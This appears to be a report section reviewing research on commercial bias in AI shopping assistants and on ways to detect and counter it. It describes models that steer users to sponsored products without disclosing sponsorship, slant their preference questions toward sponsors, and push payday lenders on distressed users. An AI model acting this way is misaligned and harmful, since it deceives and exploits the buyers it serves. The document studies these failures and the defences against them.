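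The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users whose messages suggested they were well off (64.1% of the time) than to users who seemed poorer (48.6%). When the researchers specified that a user could afford neither flight, the models recommended the expensive one 31.5% of the time on average.

In a second experiment, users asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and in about 65% of those cases the models did not say that it was sponsored. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so a developer who checked only the facts would have missed this omission.

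Telling the model to serve only the customer does not reliably stop it from recommending sponsored products. With that instruction, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in almost every condition, frequently over 90% of the time. When *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test on GPT-4o, a similar instruction lowered the rate only from 45% to 26%. Leaving out the commercial instruction is safer than adding an instruction to serve the customer.

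Advertising helps to fund free assistants, and *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) treats advertising, usage limits and subscription prices as linked choices. An assistant with no income from sellers would therefore probably charge more or answer fewer questions. A company that runs advertisements on a separate system, as OpenAI says it does, keeps the income without letting the advertisements influence the answers.

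A model without a sales goal can still be biased. In Zac and Gal's experiment, the ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini were biased towards well-known brands.

### Give every option the same treatment

The e-book chatbots often described unsponsored books briefly and flatly. A designer could prevent this with a fixed format that gives every product about the same number of sentences, the same specifications, and at least one strength and one weakness.

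People do choose badly after lopsided descriptions. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip to Paris with a chatbot that described one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and a nearby hotel in one plain sentence. The favoured hotel cost more and had lower Google ratings, and participants could check both by following a link. Half of the 30 people who had no protection chose it. No group saw equal descriptions, so the experiment does not show how many would have chosen that hotel anyway.

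The evidence that equal treatment solves the problem is weaker than it looks. The strongest user request in *Just Ask for a Table* cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open-source models, but it asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table cut the rate to 2.4%. Nearly all of the improvement could therefore come from telling the model to choose on price, which would not help Nora if she cares most about comfort.

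Describing every product at equal length can also mislead. If one pair of headphones will not connect to Nora's phone, a single sentence saying so is more useful than a balanced paragraph. It is better for the assistant to be equally candid about each product, with equal length as a rough check. A developer could test this with shoppers by keeping the products and the recommendation the same and changing only how the assistant describes the other options.

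### Show alternatives and explain the ranking

If an assistant lists three pairs of headphones and says it ranked them by sound and then by price, a shopper can see that it ignored comfort, which a single recommendation would not show. Zac and Gal call for assistants to disclose their ranking criteria and include a wider range of products, but their experiment did not test either change.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. A persuasive paragraph about why the assistant ranked the $140 pair first could therefore do more harm than a stated criterion and a link to the specifications.

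*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants compared products using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on a language model. Those with the language model finished faster, and their decisions were about as accurate when its information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a second experiment, coloured highlighting of possibly incorrect statements helped people spot errors and improved their decisions, with little effect on most other measures. Later experiments on highlighting had mixed results, so a developer would have to test it again with a current assistant.

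### Ask what the buyer wants, and ask fairly

An assistant that knows what Nora wants can make a better recommendation. But answering its questions may also make her less careful about what it recommends.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as buying earbuds or choosing a flat, with strict requirements for each decision. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, then followed their answers. The researchers made two of each person's three responses break one requirement. In one case, the buyer needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they would install it themselves, then recommended an otherwise suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

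| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the response unchanged, when it was correct | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted the response unchanged, when it broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The assistant's questions raised acceptance of good and bad responses by similar amounts and made people more satisfied. Among people who had answered questions, acceptance of a flawed response was 60% when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about and 43% when it concerned something else. Being asked about installation seems to have reassured people that the assistant had dealt with it. An assistant could counter this by listing each requirement beside the fact that meets it, though Zheng and colleagues did not test that.

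Some buyers can't answer an assistant's questions without help. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people what they wanted in a sweater, one feature at a time. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People then stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. Nora may not know whether she wants open or closed headphones until the assistant explains that open ones let in train noise.

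Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark in which a simulated shopper learns what it wants only if the assistant shows or explains the right things. No assistant led its shopper to the intended product more than 56% of the time in any category. The assistants could usually find the product when they had the full list of preferences, so the failures came mostly from what they told the shopper.

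An assistant's questions can also favour a seller. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, September 2026) showed this in a test with no human buyers. One model asked a simulated shopper a question, and a second model used the answer to recommend one of two products without knowing which was sponsored.

In one example, headphones A cost 103 and headphones B cost 114. B was far more comfortable, A was far better on another quality, and their batteries were equally good. The buyer was asked whether comfort or battery life mattered more. A buyer who cared most about comfort would say "comfort", but so would a buyer who cared most about the quality on which A was better, because the question left it out. The recommender picked B for both, which was wrong for the second buyer.

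Li ran 40 such cases under three instructions. The sponsored product won 40% of the time when the first model asked neutral questions, and also when the prompt mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product but told the model to stay helpful. It won 70% of the time when the prompt told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. Compared with neutral questions, these slanted questions led to a worse choice in 12 cases and a better one in none.

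An AI judge then checked 20 of the slanted conversations and found that every recommendation matched the shopper's answer, but five were clearly worse for the shopper than the alternative. A separate check on whether the question had covered the main trade-off flagged all 20 conversations.

Li's test shows that hiding sponsorship from the recommending model is not enough if another part of the system has that information. Developers also need to hide it from the part that asks the questions, and to check the questions as well as the answers. The test does not show that real platforms slant their questions, because Li invented the shoppers' preferences and explicitly ordered the slant.

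### Add a pause or a second opinion

Checking a recommendation takes time and effort, so an assistant should probably interrupt Karl when he is about to buy a washing machine but not a kettle. It could make him wait, ask him to write down his reasons, or warn him that a recommendation looks slanted.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a separate program that appeared as a cartoon dog beside the chat. When it detected flattery, favouritism towards a brand or one of three other manipulative tactics, the dog barked and asked the user to reconsider. Users could dismiss the warning with a click.

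People who got these warnings followed 53.7% of the chatbot's slanted suggestions, compared with 71.7% for people without help. They were also less likely to choose the worse, more expensive hotel (13% versus 50%). Requiring a written reply to each warning gave no clear extra benefit. People in that group followed 63.0% of the slanted suggestions, which did not differ significantly from the rate in either other group.

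In a session of 28 chatbot answers, people who could dismiss the warnings saw about four that did not match a planned manipulation. A shopper who gets many false alarms may start to ignore all warnings. The main measure counted only slanted suggestions, so it cannot show whether the warnings put people off good ones. With only 30 people per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

In earlier research cited by *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the interruptions that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

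A second opinion gives the buyer something to compare with the advice. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three preregistered experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI. In the first two, with 428 and 516 participants, people who always saw a second opinion accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, and their overall accuracy did not improve. In the first experiment they also took longer. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI.

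The third experiment let people choose when to get a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong AI answers without rejecting right ones more often, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. People who choose to ask may differ from those who don't, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups.

Offering shoppers a button for a second opinion on expensive purchases, such as a washing machine, therefore seems better than showing them a second opinion on every purchase. However, none of these experiments involved expensive purchases, and how often a second opinion helps will depend on how often the assistant is wrong.

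### Let users adjust the recommendation

An assistant could let Karl exclude brands, set a firm budget or re-rank products by running costs. He could then correct a bad recommendation without starting again.

*Just Ask for a Table* shows that some ways of correcting an assistant's bias towards sponsors can work much better than others. Across the ten open-source models, asking the assistant to disregard instructions that favoured sponsors cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 3.7%, while asking it to act as an independent travel adviser cut them only to 20.1%. A rule such as "cheapest acceptable flight" left the models less room to favour the sponsor. A company could put such rules on buttons so that users wouldn't have to know what to type, but a company that profits from the bias has little reason to do so.

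Adjustment also depends on noticing a problem. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, participants could mark any part of a response for the assistant to change, but even those who had answered no questions beforehand accepted 39% of the flawed responses unchanged.

Giving people control may make them more willing to use an algorithm, but willingness is a poor measure of success. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experimental studies of ways to overcome algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations, and changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. Promising methods include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective.

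These methods raise reliance whether or not the algorithm's advice is good. Telling Nora that thousands of people found an assistant useful could make her follow a biased assistant as readily as an unbiased one. A designer who treats every rise in reliance as progress would count this as an improvement even when the assistant is biased.

### A test that a developer could run

To find out whether a headphone assistant helps buyers, a developer could recruit people who want headphones and give them real money to spend. Before anyone sees advice, each person says what matters to them, and the researchers score the available products accordingly. They then assign people at random to four groups:

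| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, no advice | What people choose on their own |
| The assistant as the company plans to release it | Its actual effect on choices |
| An assistant that argues for a better option | Whether people accept good advice |
| An assistant that argues for a worse option | Whether people reject bad advice |

Researchers should test the planned version of an assistant with the same commercial instructions it will have in use, since small hints can change a model's recommendations. They should also record the questions it asks.

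The main outcome is regret, which is how much less the chosen option is worth to the buyer than the best one available. By Nora's scores, the $90 headphones are worth 22 points and the $140 pair is worth 21, so buying the $140 pair means a regret of one point. When products differ only in price, regret is the extra amount the buyer paid. If average regret is higher with the assistant than with ordinary search, the assistant is making buyers worse off by their own standards.

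After choosing, all participants answer a detection question, such as whether they noticed any attempt to steer them towards a product, and if so, which one. Asking earlier would alert them to possible steering. The group without advice also has to answer, because some people report bias even when nobody is trying to persuade them.

Comparing the groups given deliberately good and bad advice shows whether a design makes people more discerning or just more suspicious. Suppose 80% of people follow good advice from the current version and 50% follow bad advice. If a warning changes these figures to 70% and 40%, people have become equally wary of both. If it changes them to 78% and 35%, it mostly protects people from bad advice. The company should afterwards tell the people it misled that the bad advice was deliberate, and let them change their choice.

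The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share who choose an option, and d is the smallest difference between two groups that the developer wants to detect. The standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n). A test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d at the usual 5% significance level when d is about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives n ≈ 15.7p(1 − p)/d², and the 15.7 is rounded to 16.

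Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points around 50% takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 400 people per group, or 1,600 across all four groups. At the £3 per participant that Zheng and colleagues paid, that would cost £4,800 plus the cost of the headphones. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 1,600 people per group, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed. A test with 30 people per group, like the one of the barking dog, can reliably detect only differences of about 37 points or more in a single yes-or-no choice.

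Testing whether a new design reduces the influence of bad advice more than that of good advice takes more people than a two-group comparison, because it compares two differences. It needs four groups, one for each combination of design (old or new) and advice (good or bad). This doubles the variance of the estimate, so detecting a 10-point gap between the two effects requires about 800 people per group, or 3,200 in total.

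Developers have already run similar experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends results that Google published for its Gemini 3 Pro model, reports tests with people in the United States, Britain and India. The tests covered public policy, finance and health, and some of the decisions had real consequences. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and how much these changed what people believed and did. Tests of shopping assistants should measure both, because a model that rarely tries to manipulate people may still be very effective when it does.

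### Can simulated shoppers replace people?

Language models can play thousands of shoppers in an afternoon, which makes them an attractive way to test an assistant that a company updates every week. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Fu and colleagues (2025) checked how closely these simulated shoppers resemble real ones. Forty people each did two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The researchers then gave a language model a description of each person, based on a survey of their background, habits and personality, and had it repeat the tasks.

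The simulated shoppers matched people well on whether to buy something, with a score of 0.9 out of 1. This may have been easy to match, because the tasks told people to find a product and add it to their basket if they liked it. The simulated shopper and the real one chose the same product only about 2% of the time, and their conversations with Rufus soon diverged.

Two real people with the same tastes might rarely pick the same chair from Amazon's range either, so the 2% does not prove that the simulation is useless. A developer mostly needs to know whether advice changes simulated shoppers' choices as much as it changes people's. Researchers could test this by rerunning the e-book experiments with simulated readers and checking for both the large effect of open persuasion and the smaller effect of hidden persuasion. Reproducing only the large effect would not be enough, because a simulated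 shopper that accepts every recommendation would also produce one.

Data for such checks are becoming available. *ConvApparel* (2026) contains conversations between shoppers and a clothing recommender, collected to test simulated users. After each shopping task, the shoppers answered questions about individual turns, including how likely they were to buy a product recommended in that turn and whether they had felt annoyed or confused.

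For now, simulated shoppers are useful for finding faults before a test with people. They can reveal that an assistant ignores a budget or asks one-sided questions. Wu and colleagues found, without using human customers, that models recommended expensive flights. But a company should test with people before relying on any estimate of how many customers would have bought those flights.

### Should an assistant owe its user loyalty?

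Zac and Gal argue that lawmakers should seriously consider giving AI assistants duties like those of a fiduciary, such as a lawyer, who must act in a client's interest. An assistant's operator would then have to put the user's interests ahead of those of advertisers and its own platform. No one has tested such a duty on shopping assistants.

One objection to a law requiring a retailer's assistant to recommend cheaper shops is that the assistant is openly there to sell the retailer's products. Customers don't expect a salesperson in an electronics shop to send them to a cheaper shop across the road. Such a law would also lead many shops to stop offering an assistant, and customers would lose a convenient way to ask whether a kettle works on British voltage.

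The objection is persuasive about which shops and products an assistant has to mention, but less so about how the assistant treats the products it does mention. This is because knowing that an adviser was selling something gave people little protection in the e-book and index fund experiments.

A narrower duty would suit shops better. Their assistants could promote the shop's own products, but could not recommend a dominated option, hide a price, ignore a requirement the customer had stated or promote products likely to harm the customer. The last rule is needed because GPT-5.1 recommended payday lenders to users in financial distress 71% of the time when Wu and colleagues told it to promote them. In *Just Ask for a Table*, two older OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials.

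The case for a full duty of loyalty is stronger for general assistants such as ChatGPT, which people treat as advisers rather than shops. The duty would be hard to enforce for individual purchases, because nobody can prove that recommending the $140 headphones to Nora was disloyal if she might have liked them more. Regulators could instead compare many recommendations and check whether brands that pay the company appear more often than similar brands that don't. They could also inspect the system prompts, but an instruction to serve the customer would not be enough, since GPT-5.1 recommended the sponsored flight more often when given one.
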